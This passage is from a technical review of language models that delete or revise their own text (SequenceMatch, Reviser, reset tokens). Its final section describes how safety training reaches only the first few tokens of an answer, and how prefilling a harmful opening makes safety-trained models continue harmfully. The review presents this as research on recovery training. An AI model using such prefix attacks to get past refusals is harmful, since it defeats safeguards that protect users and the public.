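The same cancellation shows what J becomes when α is very small. For Cundy and Ermon's KL version, φ(x) = −e⁻ˣ is close to −1 + x when x is near zero, so (1/α)φ(αr) approaches r − 1/α. The constant 1/α has no effect on training. Both halves of the estimate of V(s₀) can use the data text, which turns the sum into

Σᵢ γⁱ {ℓ(aᵢ | sᵢ) − γV(sᵢ₊₁) − V(sᵢ) + γV(sᵢ₊₁)} = Σᵢ γⁱ {ℓ(aᵢ | sᵢ) − V(sᵢ)} = Σᵢ γⁱ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

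This is maximum likelihood with less weight on later tokens. With γ = 0.99, for example, the 100th token counts about 37% as much as the first.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved a closely related result for supervised fine-tuning. If γ = 1 and φ is a straight line, IQ-Learn is the same as maximum likelihood on text that only grows. An ordinary fine-tuned model therefore also implies a score for each token. When Li and colleagues changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in a worked arithmetic answer, the score, measured relative to a half-trained copy of the model, dropped at the wrong digit. They then trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters further on these scores. On one benchmark, another language model judged the new answers better than those of the original fine-tuned models in 57 to 67 per cent of comparisons.

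For the χ² version, (1/α)φ(αr) is exactly r − (α/4)r². Apart from a similar penalty on the finished text, the loss is then

J = Σᵢ γⁱ {log p(aᵢ | sᵢ) − (α/4) r(sᵢ, aᵢ)²}

This is maximum likelihood with a penalty on large implied scores. It too becomes weighted maximum likelihood as α goes to zero. Wulfmeier and colleagues derive the same form in a different way. The penalty connects neighbouring steps because it compares the logit of an action with the value of the next text.

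Tests of this loss used models with up to 3 billion parameters, without a backspace and mostly without generated text. Compared with maximum likelihood, it gave small gains in summarisation, translation and school mathematics, and more varied answers. The implied scores also became informative. In a summarisation task, scores from a version trained with a small share of generated text had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality, against −0.05 for maximum likelihood.

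The loss and the divergence have the same optimum if the logits can take any values, but J for an imperfect model is not that model's divergence from the data. In the "Sydney" example, both models choose "Canberra" with probability 0.8, so their losses on the original data approach the same value as α goes to zero. Yet the KL divergences from the data's occupancy measure to theirs are 0.223 and 0.046. To learn to delete, the model needs a training signal in texts that the original data do not contain.

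### The penalty on the model's own text

Part of that signal comes from the mixture divergence. Cundy and Ermon add the squared penalty on generated text as well as on data. In the notation above, this subtracts

(α/4) Σⱼ γʲ r(uⱼ, bⱼ)²

where bⱼ is the model's action in the generated text uⱼ. Unlike the earlier sum over generated text, this one does not cancel. It ties the logit of each action in an unfamiliar text to the value of the text that follows. For a backspace, the following text may be a familiar one.

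Garg and colleagues had used this two-sided penalty as a practical fix. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, then proved that it corresponds to the χ² divergence between the data and the even mixture. If a pair has weight d in the data and m in the model's behaviour, the best critic gives it the score

r = 2(d − m)/(d + m)

with the constants that Cundy and Ermon use. The score always lies between −2 and 2. With the penalty on the data alone, the best score is 2(1 − m/d), which falls without limit as d approaches zero. In that case a single strange token can produce an enormous target for the network. Al-Hafez and colleagues identify such unbounded scores as a source of instability.

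They also show that the mixture objective resembles reinforcement learning with fixed rewards. It pulls the implied scores towards 2 on the data and −2 on the model's behaviour, so pairs that occur equally often in both are pulled towards zero.

A rough calculation shows why the best response is to return to familiar text. Take the model that never deletes "Sydney", with γ = 0.9. The critic assigns about 0.22 to pairs on the correct path, which the model visits slightly too rarely, and −2 to everything after "Sydney". Suppose that it also assigns −2 to the backspace, and leave out the entropy bonus. Keeping "Sydney" then yields −2 at every step, a total of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Deleting it yields −2 once and leads back to the correct path, which is worth 0.22/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 2.2, so the total is −2 + 0.9 × 2.2 ≈ 0.

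The calculation had to assume a score for the backspace because it never followed "Sydney" in the data or in this model's output. Al-Hafez and colleagues note that the best critic's score is arbitrary for a pairing of context and action that appears in neither. A model can therefore learn little about deleting until it sometimes tries it or sees examples, which the planted mistakes supply.

The mixture penalty also makes the derivation approximate. The penalty depends on the model's behaviour even when the critic is fixed, so the simple formula that turns Q-values into probabilities no longer gives the exact best response. Al-Hafez and colleagues correct this with an extra network. In their experiments on simulated walking robots, the correction made little difference, but using fixed targets for the expert's behaviour helped considerably. SequenceMatch keeps the simple formula, and nobody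 seems to have measured the resulting error for text.

### What training looks like in practice

Cundy and Ermon store generated texts in a replay buffer, which holds 1,000 texts and replaces the oldest first. They can reuse old texts because the telescoping sum holds for text from any policy. The mixture penalty strictly requires text from the current model, so using texts from slightly earlier versions adds another approximation, probably a small one if the model changes slowly.

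SequenceMatch also combines its new loss with ordinary imitation. Training starts with imitation alone, for 10,000 steps on arithmetic or 1,000 on general text. Over the next 2,000 steps, the weight on imitation falls from 1 to 0.2, where it stays until the end of training, and the SequenceMatch loss takes up the rest. The imitation loss also teaches the model to backspace, since it uses the documents with planted mistakes. Starting with imitation alone probably also helps because the mixture divergence changes little while the model is still far from the data.

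Direct evidence for choosing χ² over other divergences is limited. Cundy and Ermon report that the mixture version produced better text than plain χ². They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another bounded measure, on arithmetic problems. The model trained with it reached 60 per cent accuracy, against 85 to 90 per cent for χ², and the size of the training updates often spiked. The likely cause is that its φ is undefined for scores below −log 2, so they had to replace it with a straight line there. They kept all the other settings from the χ² experiments, which may have put Jensen–Shannon at a disadvantage.

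Garg and colleagues found no such gap in a simulated moon-landing task. With one expert demonstration and ten repetitions, the Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and χ² divergences performed about equally well, and KL did worse. Both comparisons are small, but they suggest that numerical behaviour matters at least as much as what a divergence penalises in theory.

### A perfect match would never backspace

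Cundy and Ermon build the data's policy from ordinary documents and set the probability of every editing action to zero. A model that matched this policy exactly would never use its backspace. Deleting reduces the divergence only while the model still writes text that the data do not contain.

The benefit of deleting mistakes shrinks as the model improves. When the model in the example writes "Sydney" with probability 0.2, deleting it lowers the KL divergence by 0.177. When the probability is 0.02, deleting it lowers the divergence by 0.016, from 0.020 to 0.004. If the model never writes "Sydney", any use of the backspace increases the divergence. The entropy term keeps some probability on every action, so the model may still backspace occasionally, but it does so at random rather than to correct mistakes.

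Planted mistakes change the target, because the altered documents do contain backspaces. The labels leave out the planted tokens, so a model that imitated these documents perfectly could delete "umbrella" from "The capital is umbrella" but would never write it. This ability would matter only if something else inserted the word, as the experimenters do during training.

The backspace therefore compensates for imperfect imitation, which is also the reason generated text is useful for training. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested training on generated text with a T5 model that could only append. On school mathematics, it barely improved accuracy, though the answers became more varied. Their explanation is that a model that can only append cannot fully recover from a mistake, so it learns little about recovery from training on its own text. They consider added actions, such as SequenceMatch's backspace,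 a promising way to make this training more useful.

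## Does a backspace improve text, and which mistakes does it catch?

Cundy and Ermon tested SequenceMatch by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on arithmetic, translation and web text. The resulting models mostly did better than ordinary ones, but the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from deleting mistakes. Diab's 2026 experiments with Reviser use smaller models, of 100 and 300 million parameters, and measure more directly which tokens a model deletes.

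### Arithmetic and translation

The main arithmetic task was addition and subtraction in different number bases, with questions such as "In base 7, what is -1240 - -4156?". Cundy and Ermon trained on 5,000 questions, tested on 200 others and repeated the training with a second random seed. They compared three kinds of model. The first learned by maximum likelihood from ordinary solutions. The second, which they call behavioural cloning, used the same kind of loss on solutions with planted mistakes and backspaces. The third added the SequenceMatch loss.

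Some of the planted mistakes were random tokens from the whole vocabulary, which rarely resemble arithmetic errors. Others were drawn at random from all the digits valid in the question's base, so some must have been correct by chance, about one in seven in base 7 and half in base 2.

SequenceMatch beat both alternatives and reached 85 to 90 per cent accuracy. Without planted mistakes its advantage was small, because the model had no examples of backspacing. Planting random tokens helped SequenceMatch somewhat but did not help behavioural cloning. Planting digits helped both, and behavioural cloning improved roughly in proportion to the number of digits. Cundy and Ermon attribute this to data augmentation, in which varied training examples make a model generally more robust.

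Cundy and Ermon also began the answers to four test questions with random digits, and the model deleted them every time. They count three of the four final answers as correct, but only two of the printed answers match the solutions. For 4354 + 33 in base 8, the model removed the random digit but still got the sum wrong, writing 4417 instead of 4407.

The table shows results for three more tasks at two rates of planted mistakes. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation.

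| Task and rate of planted mistakes | Maximum likelihood | Behavioural cloning | SequenceMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French, 2% (BLEU) | 31 ± 2 | 32 ± 2 | 37 ± 4 |
| English to French, 20% (BLEU) | 31 ± 2 | 34 ± 2 | 36 ± 4 |
| Multiplication, 2% (accuracy) | 49% ± 4 | 51% ± 2 | 53% ± 3 |
| Multiplication, 20% (accuracy) | 49% ± 4 | 50% ± 3 | 56% ± 4 |
| Prime factors, 2% (accuracy) | 4% ± 3 | 7% ± 2 | 6% ± 4 |
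| Prime factors, 20% (accuracy) | 4% ± 3 | 6% ± 3 | 8% ± 4 |

SequenceMatch has the highest score in five of the six rows, but most of the differences are small compared with the error ranges. Cundy and Ermon consider the prime-factor results too noisy to be informative.

In one printed translation, the model used the backspace to correct its own mistakes. It wrote the English word "call" in a French sentence, deleted it and continued with "rentrait" (went back). A few words later it wrote "bureaut", deleted the last fragment and finished the word as "bureau". Both errors were easy to spot, since one was a word in the wrong language and the other was a misspelling.

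### Web text and MAUVE

For general text, Cundy and Ermon gave each model 256 tokens of a web page and let it write 256 more. Their main measure was MAUVE, which compares a whole set of generated texts with a set of human ones. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, usually GPT-2, turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style.
2. A clustering program sorts all the texts into groups of similar ones.
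3. For each set, MAUVE records what share of the texts falls into each group.
4. It compares the two lists of shares with mixtures of both, using the KL divergence, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

A score of 1 means the two sets are spread over the groups in the same way. The score drops if the model writes kinds of text that people don't, or fails to write kinds that they do. MAUVE is therefore sensitive to gibberish and endless repetition, but it is a poor measure of accuracy, because replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in an article would almost certainly leave it in the same group.

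| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 6.99 |
| Maximum likelihood with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 7.02 |
| Maximum likelihood with unlikelihood loss | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 7.10 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 7.13 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 7 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of one in seven. SequenceMatch has slightly worse perplexity than maximum likelihood, as expected, since maximum likelihood training optimises perplexity. Both methods produced equally diverse text, with a score of 0.56.

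The error ranges for MAUVE come from two draws of 1,000 samples, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The gain over maximum likelihood is probably real, but the lead over the unlikelihood loss is no larger than the error range.

The method that produced this gain took about 5.4 times as long per update as maximum likelihood. On arithmetic, where the texts are shorter and quicker to generate, an update took less than twice as long as with maximum likelihood. Cundy and Ermon do not report how well maximum likelihood would do with the same computing time.

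### What earned the gain?

SequenceMatch changes the loss and adds an action. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need all four combinations. The web-text comparison has three:

| MAUVE | No backspace | Backspace |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| SequenceMatch loss | not tested | 0.91 |

Adding the backspace and training on examples of it made no measurable difference with the ordinary loss. The gain therefore came either from the new loss alone or from the new loss and the backspace together.

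The unlikelihood result gives some reason to think that the loss could have achieved much of the improvement without the backspace. In unlikelihood training, the model continues a text, and the loss lowers the probability of problematic tokens, such as those that repeat an earlier phrase. Like SequenceMatch, this method trains on text the model has generated, and although the model cannot delete anything, it closed two thirds of the gap between maximum likelihood and SequenceMatch. Cundy and Ermon object that a rule against repetition doesn't suit every task. In arithmetic, for example, a correct answer may well contain repeated digits.

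The arithmetic results suggest the opposite. With no planted mistakes, SequenceMatch had its new loss but no examples of backspacing, which is the closest available test of the missing combination. It barely improved on maximum likelihood. It gained more only when the training solutions contained mistakes and deletions. However, planted digits also helped the behavioural-cloning model, so some of the improvement may come from more varied training data.

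A simple test would be to forbid a trained SequenceMatch model from using the backspace while it writes and measure the drop in quality. Cundy and Ermon do not report such a test, or how often their models deleted anything in free writing.

### How Reviser learns to delete

At each step, Reviser inserts a token at a cursor, moves the cursor, deletes the token to the left of the cursor or stops. Each move covers 1, 2, 4 or any other power of two up to 512 tokens, and longer jumps take several moves. A separate program carries out the actions and prevents the model from changing the prompt during generation.

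Reviser keeps deleted tokens in its context, whereas a SequenceMatch model does not. Reviser followed 94 per cent of its deletions with a different token.

Human texts do not record the order in which people wrote them, so Diab invented a "run-and-jump" order. The simulated writer types the next token with a probability of 0.82 and otherwise jumps to an unwritten gap, sometimes leaving a hole to fill later. To teach deletion, Diab inserted a wrong token, usually taken from within four positions in the same text, before 5 per cent of the correct ones. The writer types the wrong token, deletes it immediately and types the correct one.

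### Which planted tokens does it delete?

Diab took 400 half-written texts, added one token to each as if the model had just typed it, and measured the probability that the next action was a deletion. The ranges in the table cover both model sizes, with and without later reinforcement learning.

| Token just before the test | Chance of immediate deletion |
|---|---|
| A repeat of the token before it | 0.85–0.87 |
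| A token from within four positions, as in training | 0.51–0.53 |
| A random token from the vocabulary | 0.14–0.19 |
| A plausible substitute written by GPT-2 | 0.05 |
| The correct token | 0.04 |

The second row combines two cases. The model deleted the nearby token with a probability of about 0.8 if that token also occurred among the four tokens just before it, and about 0.3 otherwise. The model had mostly learned to react to words it had just seen.

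The low figure for plausible substitutes is partly justified, because many of them were acceptable. GPT-2 gave 46 per cent of them a higher probability than the original token. But even when GPT-2 gave the substitute a probability below 0.01, Reviser deleted it only 7 to 9 per cent of the time. When Diab let Reviser take five more actions, it still did not delete any planted token that its first action had left in place.

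Suppose 100 of every 10,000 tokens in ordinary writing are wrong. At these rates, the model would delete roughly 400 of the 9,900 correct tokens. If the wrong tokens were all repeats, it would also delete about 86 of them, so about one in six of its deletions would remove a mistake. If they were all plausible substitutes, it would delete 5 of them, and only about one in 100 of its deletions would remove a mistake. Deleting a correct token usually does little harm because the model can write it again, but deleting and rewriting it takes extra steps.

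### The model deletes what it has practised on

Diab then varied the planted mistakes and trained a separate 100-million-parameter model for each version, using the same texts. The last column gives GPT-2's perplexity on the text each model generated, where lower values mean more predictable text.

| Planted mistake | Deletes a random token | Deletes a repeat | Deletes a correct token | Perplexity |
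|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby token, deleted at once | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 25.6 |
| Nearby token, deleted 1 token later | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 29.1 |
| Nearby token, deleted 3 tokens later | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 30.4 |
| Nearby token, deleted at the end | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34.6 |
| Token drawn by its overall frequency, deleted at once | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 25.4 |
| Token written by GPT-2, deleted at once | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 27.7 |

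The mistakes the model caught depended on which wrong tokens were planted in its training text. It learned to delete repeats when the planted tokens came from nearby text, and out-of-place words when they were drawn by overall frequency. In another version, with a different writing order and uniformly random planted tokens, the model deleted random tokens with a probability of 0.75 but repeats with a probability of only 0.03. Diab found that raising the share of planted mistakes from 5 to 10 per cent helped a little. The model then deleted 89 per cent of repeats, but also 7 per cent of correct tokens.

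Training on GPT-2's tokens taught the model little about random tokens or repeats. GPT-2's tokens are the closest to the errors that language models make, but also the hardest to tell from good text. A model of this size may lack the knowledge to distinguish them.

The results on delayed correction are harder to interpret. The models that learned to delete later still deleted tokens in free writing, but the test measures only the next action, so it can't show whether they made corrections after the intended delay. Their text was clearly worse. Correction at the end of the text raised perplexity by 9, while repeating the main recipe changed it by about 2. Delayed correction matters because many mistakes become apparent only afterwards, for example when a sum fails to balance. Neither Reviser nor SequenceMatch provides good evidence that a model can learn to go back and fix such mistakes.

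### Deletion in free writing

When the 100- and 300-million-parameter models wrote freely, they made about 3 deletions per 100 new tokens. All but 15 of the 68,526 deletions removed the token the model had just generated.

The deleted tokens were unusual in their context. GPT-2 gave them a median probability of 0.002, compared with 0.085 for the tokens the model kept, and rated the replacement as more probable than the deleted token in 68 to 71 per cent of cases. Diab warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because sampling again after deleting a very improbable token will probably produce a likelier one, even if the model has not identified what was wrong. In 6 per cent of cases the model generated the same token again.

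The model caught repeats better than other mistakes in the test, but its finished texts were no less repetitive. The share of repeated four-token sequences was 0.6 percentage points higher than with the same training without deletion. Reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty on such sequences lowered the share by about 3 points. One likely reason the backspace didn't help is that the model seldom repeats a token immediately, so most of its repetition is of longer phrases. By the time a phrase has clearly repeated, a single backspace deletes too little to remove it.

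### Do judges prefer the text?

Diab had three language models compare Reviser's writing with that of an ordinary left-to-right model of the same size. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model built for such comparisons. Judges tend to favour longer texts, so Diab cut both texts to the same length. Diab also showed each pair in both orders. The table gives Reviser's share of wins, counting a tie as half.

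| Reviser model | Skywork | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters, no deletion | 52% | 24% | 18% |
| 100 million, with deletion | 53% | 22% | 19% |
| 100 million, with deletion and reinforcement learning | 53% | 29% | 27% |
| 300 million, with deletion | 45% | 27% | 19% |

The two stronger judges clearly preferred the ordinary model. Skywork was also less consistent: in comparisons with other public models, it gave the same verdict in 76 to 84 per cent of cases when the order of the texts was reversed, compared with at least 93 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

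The first two rows isolate the effect of deletion better than any comparison in the SequenceMatch experiments, because the two models trained on the same texts in the same writing order. Their scores differ by less than their margins of error, so at this size, learning to delete did not noticeably improve the writing.

Reviser's losses to the ordinary model come mainly from its jumps. In the ablations, a version that wrote from left to right won about three quarters of its comparisons with the run-and-jump model. Adding deletion to left-to-right writing, which is close to the SequenceMatch setting, raised the win rate to about four fifths. But the margin of error was 7 percentage points, and an exact repeat of one recipe shifted the score by up to 10 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

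Deletion was more useful when the model started from somebody else's draft. Diab trained a version called Reviser-Edit to move through a draft and change only the faulty parts, and compared it with an ordinary model trained to rewrite the whole text. On CoEdIT, a collection of editing tasks, Reviser-Edit's SARI score was 7.2 points higher than the ordinary model's at 100 million parameters and 4.5 points higher at 300 million. SARI measures whether a model adds, deletes and keeps the right words. Reviser-Edit also needed a third as many steps.

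Reviser-Edit's lead came from tasks that ask for neutral wording, where the ordinary model changed text it should have kept. On those tasks, returning the draft untouched scored higher than either model. The ordinary model was better at correcting grammar and at recognising finished work. When Diab supplied already corrected sentences from a second collection, the smaller ordinary model left 30 per cent of them unchanged, while Reviser-Edit left only 5 per cent.

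### Revision in code and in diffusion models

Other recent systems let larger models revise what they have written. In *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to repair security flaws while writing code, using about 1,000 real security fixes in C and C++ as training examples. To make a repair, the model produces a special token, copies the faulty code and writes a replacement, which a separate program then swaps in.

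As a control, they also trained a second copy of the model on the same fixes but gave it only the repaired code. This comparison helps show what caused the gain.

| Share of code that passes security checks | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 64.4% | 76.0% |
| Trained on repaired code only | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Trained to revise | 73.8% | 83.5% |

Most of the improvement depended on learning to revise. The control is imperfect because the second copy also never saw a flaw next to its repair, and seeing both may help even a model that cannot revise. Still, the control provides stronger evidence for an undo action than the web-text comparison in SequenceMatch.

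Security flaws are plausible mistakes because the code usually compiles and works. Yang and colleagues' result suggests that a model can learn to catch plausible errors if it has enough knowledge and practises on real examples of a recognisable type. However, when the researchers read 40 revised programs, they found that a third of the revisions had nothing to do with security. When they made the revision token more likely, the model used 1.54 times as many tokens, but its security score rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

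Diffusion language models start from a block of blanks and fill in many positions at once over several rounds, so they can easily change an earlier token. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Replacement*, took a 16-billion-parameter model that could already replace tokens and taught it to insert and delete them as well. Adding a missing word through replacement alone means shifting every later word in the block by one place. The average score on twelve benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 57.1, although five of the twelve scores fell. When the model had to fill in a whole block at once and repair it afterwards, the average rose from 27.5 to 47.2.

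The practice errors also differed from Reviser's, because Wang and colleagues trained the model partly on its own output from earlier rounds. *BackPlay*, another paper on self-correction in diffusion models, notes that the RemeDi system draws its practice errors uniformly from the vocabulary, so they do not reproduce the structured errors that a real model makes.

### What does a deletion detect?

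Cundy and Ermon replaced the last token of several web-text prompts with a random one and let the SequenceMatch model continue. In all but one of the printed examples, the model immediately used a backspace to delete the random token. The exception was a news report about a close election that ended "A recount is not automatic, operations". The model kept "operations" and continued with "manager Michael McLaughlin said", making the random word part of the job title of a person who was not in the article.

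"Operations" was as random as the other planted tokens, but a sensible sentence could follow it. Reviser likewise deleted conspicuous repeats and left plausible substitutes alone. Both models seem to react to a token that fits badly with the text before it, especially if it resembles the mistakes in their training. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the tokens their diffusion model later edited tended to be those it had first written with low confidence.

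A bad fit with the surrounding text is a useful sign of an error, but many errors fit well, as "Sydney" does after "The capital is". Such an error can grow, as the invented operations manager did, because the text after it makes it look more natural.

Deleting a bad token also doesn't guarantee that what follows will fit the earlier text. In another sample, the prompt was an opinion column about Barack Obama that ended in a stray Japanese character. The model deleted the character but then continued with a report from a Korean pop concert.

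## How is a model trained to abandon an unsafe answer and start again?

An unsafe answer usually fits the request before it, so a model that deletes only text that doesn't fit its context would keep it. To retract an unsafe answer, a model has to detect harm in text it is already writing. Ordinary safety training does little to teach this, because it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

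### Safety training a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a safety-trained Gemma model of the same size began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable". The base versions of these models, which have had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 per cent of the time for Llama and 85.4 per cent for Gemma. When the researchers started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent. The base models had already learned from ordinary documents that text that starts as a refusal normally continues as one.

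Safety training can make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening words of its answers, and Qi and colleagues found signs that this happens. They compared the next-token probabilities of the base and safety-trained versions of a model at each point in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 57 per cent of cases.

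If training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0005 and changes nothing else, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely. But if the model does produce that token, it is as likely as before to complete the harmful answer.

Neither of the usual training stages teaches a model to recover from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers for fine-tuning have no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for what it would write after one.

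Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the size of the training updates. Maximum-likelihood training raises the score of the correct token in proportion to one minus its probability. The update is proportional to 0.95 for a refusal token with probability 0.05, but to only 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, its later tokens are easy to predict, so training on them changes the model little. They prove this for the ideal case in which the later tokens are nearly certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probabilities rose steeply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5, where the update is still half its maximum size. The explanation therefore accounts for a strong bias towards early tokens, but not for a complete lack of learning later on. *Rethinking Deep Alignment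 Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to updates that concentrate on early tokens.

### Practising the turn from harm to refusal

To train the later tokens, Qi and colleagues wrote examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. Each example combines a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model receives the instruction and the first k tokens of h, and training raises the probability of r. With h₁…h_k for those tokens, the loss is

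α × E[−log p(r | x, h₁…h_k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

In half of the cases k is 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless instructions x′ with the model's own original answers y′ to keep the model helpful. The weight α was 0.2.

After training on only 256 such examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat differed from its base model much further into harmful answers than before. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 4.5 per cent of cases, down from 57.0 per cent. In a helpfulness test, it beat a fixed reference model in 49.5 per cent of comparisons, down from 51.8 per cent.

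How far into an answer the effect lasts depends on the training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that newer models such as gpt-oss also stop refusing once a harmful answer is under way, and that recovery training like Qi and colleagues' helps less as the harmful opening gets longer. The order of training examples also matters. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), preference tuning in stages suppressed unsafe tokens deep in an answer about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. When their reasoning was unsafe, the trained models reached a safe final answer more often than the original models did.

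A model trained on Qi and colleagues' examples still corrects itself only in words, so the harmful opening stays in its answer.

### The reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a special reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the program discards the partial answer and the model begins a new one. They trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO.

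Both stages use prompts with one safe answer, y⁺, and one unsafe answer, y⁻. Such pairs are common in safety datasets, but ordinary fine-tuning drops the unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe answer at a random point and pass the opening to Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They repeat this with new random cuts until they get an unsafe prefix, an opening that is already harmful. Training on a complete unsafe answer would teach the model to reset only after wasting many tokens, while an opening of one or two words might contain no sign of harm.

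For a prompt x and an unsafe prefix o, the fine-tuning loss is

L = −E[log p(reset, y⁺ | x, o)] − E[log p(y⁺ | x)]

The first term teaches the model to produce the reset token and then the safe answer after o. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. The unsafe prefix is only context, so the loss never rewards the model for writing it. Cundy and Ermon took the same precaution with the mistakes they planted.

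For DPO, Zhang and colleagues construct two kinds of preference pair:

| Preferred text | Rejected text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prefix, reset, safe answer | The complete unsafe answer | Reset after unsafe text |
| The complete safe answer | Opening of the safe answer, reset, unsafe answer | Do not reset after safe text |

In the first kind, the preferred text contains harmful words, which might seem to encourage them. The DPO loss shows why it does not. For a preferred text w and a rejected text l, the loss is

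L = −log σ(β [log (p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)) − log (p(l | x) / p₀(l | x))])

Here p₀ is the model before preference tuning, β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to p₀, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Both texts in the pair begin with the same prefix o, so log p(o | x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, as does the matching term for p₀. This leaves a comparison between resetting after o to answer safely and continuing from o to finish the unsafe answer.

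The cancellation also means that these pairs do not directly discourage unsafe openings. They teach the model what to do after one.

A weakness of the second kind of pair is that it never penalises a reset that replaces one safe answer with another. After the shared opening cancels, the pair compares finishing the safe answer with resetting into an unsafe one. The model can satisfy this preference by making the unsafe answer less likely, with little change to the probability of the reset token. Zhang and colleagues mention another kind of pair that would penalise resets between safe answers, but for simplicity they did not try it.

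### One reset instead of many backspaces

Zhang and colleagues limit the model to one reset per answer. An unsafe prefix, a reset token and a new answer then form one ordinary training sequence, which needs no special masks or copied tokens. They did not use Cundy and Ermon's backspace because the standard tools for fine-tuning and preference tuning are built for text that only grows. They also observed that answers after a reset were almost always safe, so a second reset would seldom help.

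The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, whereas a SequenceMatch backspace removes the deleted text from context. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping the failed attempt in context can help the model write a safer replacement.

Once the model has finished, the program looks for the reset token and returns only the text after it. If the model has reset more than once despite its training, the program returns the text after the last reset. Like any undo action, a reset fully protects the user only if the program delays showing the text.

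### Results on ordinary harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, because the released chat versions had already been through heavy safety training. About a tenth of the training pairs (1,367) concerned safety, and the rest (12,260) concerned helpfulness. In early trials, an even split made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary models on the same data without the reset token.

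The test had 1,033 harmful prompts from four public collections. The models used greedy decoding, and Llama Guard 2 classified their answers as safe or unsafe. MT-Bench scores helpfulness out of 10.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers: ordinary | Unsafe answers: with reset token | MT-Bench: ordinary | MT-Bench: with reset token | Prompts on which the model reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fine-tuning only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 5.05 | 4.88 | 2.4% |
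| Gemma, with preference tuning | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.20 | 4.96 | 60.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuning only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 6.67 | 6.82 | 0.2% |
| Llama, with preference tuning | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.68 | 7.12 | 49.9% |

The paper's abstract gives an unsafe-answer rate of 6.1 per cent for the ordinary Llama model, but its results table gives 5.2 per cent after preference tuning. The reset token reduced Llama's unsafe answers from about 54 to 15 and Gemma's from about 112 to 63. Llama improved on all four collections, but Gemma did worse on one, with 8 unsafe answers out of 100 instead of 5. Helpfulness fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Llama.

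After fine-tuning alone, the models rarely reset. The fine-tuned Llama model reset on about two of the 1,033 prompts, although roughly 50 of its answers were unsafe. It had partly learned to reset, because it did so in about two thirds of cases when the experimenters supplied a compliant opening, but it rarely reset on text it had written itself. Preference tuning made resetting much more likely.

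One weakness of the experiment is that Llama Guard 2 filtered the training pairs, selected the unsafe prefixes and judged the final answers. A model that learned the classifier's biases would score well even where the classifier was wrong.

### Repeated sampling and a simple account

The reset token's advantage grew when the models used sampling instead of greedy search. The ordinary Llama model's share of unsafe answers rose from 5.2 to 14.4 per cent, while the share for the Llama model with the reset token rose from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. For Gemma, the share rose from 10.8 to 25.2 per cent without the reset token and from 6.1 to 7.6 per cent with it. Even with the safer of two sampled answers, the ordinary models were less safe than the models with the reset token were with one.

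The effect of the reset token can be described with three probabilities. Let u be the chance that the first answer is unsafe, d the chance that the model catches an unsafe answer and resets, and s the chance that the replacement is also unsafe. The user receives an unsafe answer if the model fails to catch one, which has chance u(1 − d), or if it catches one but replaces it with another, which has chance uds. The visible rate is therefore

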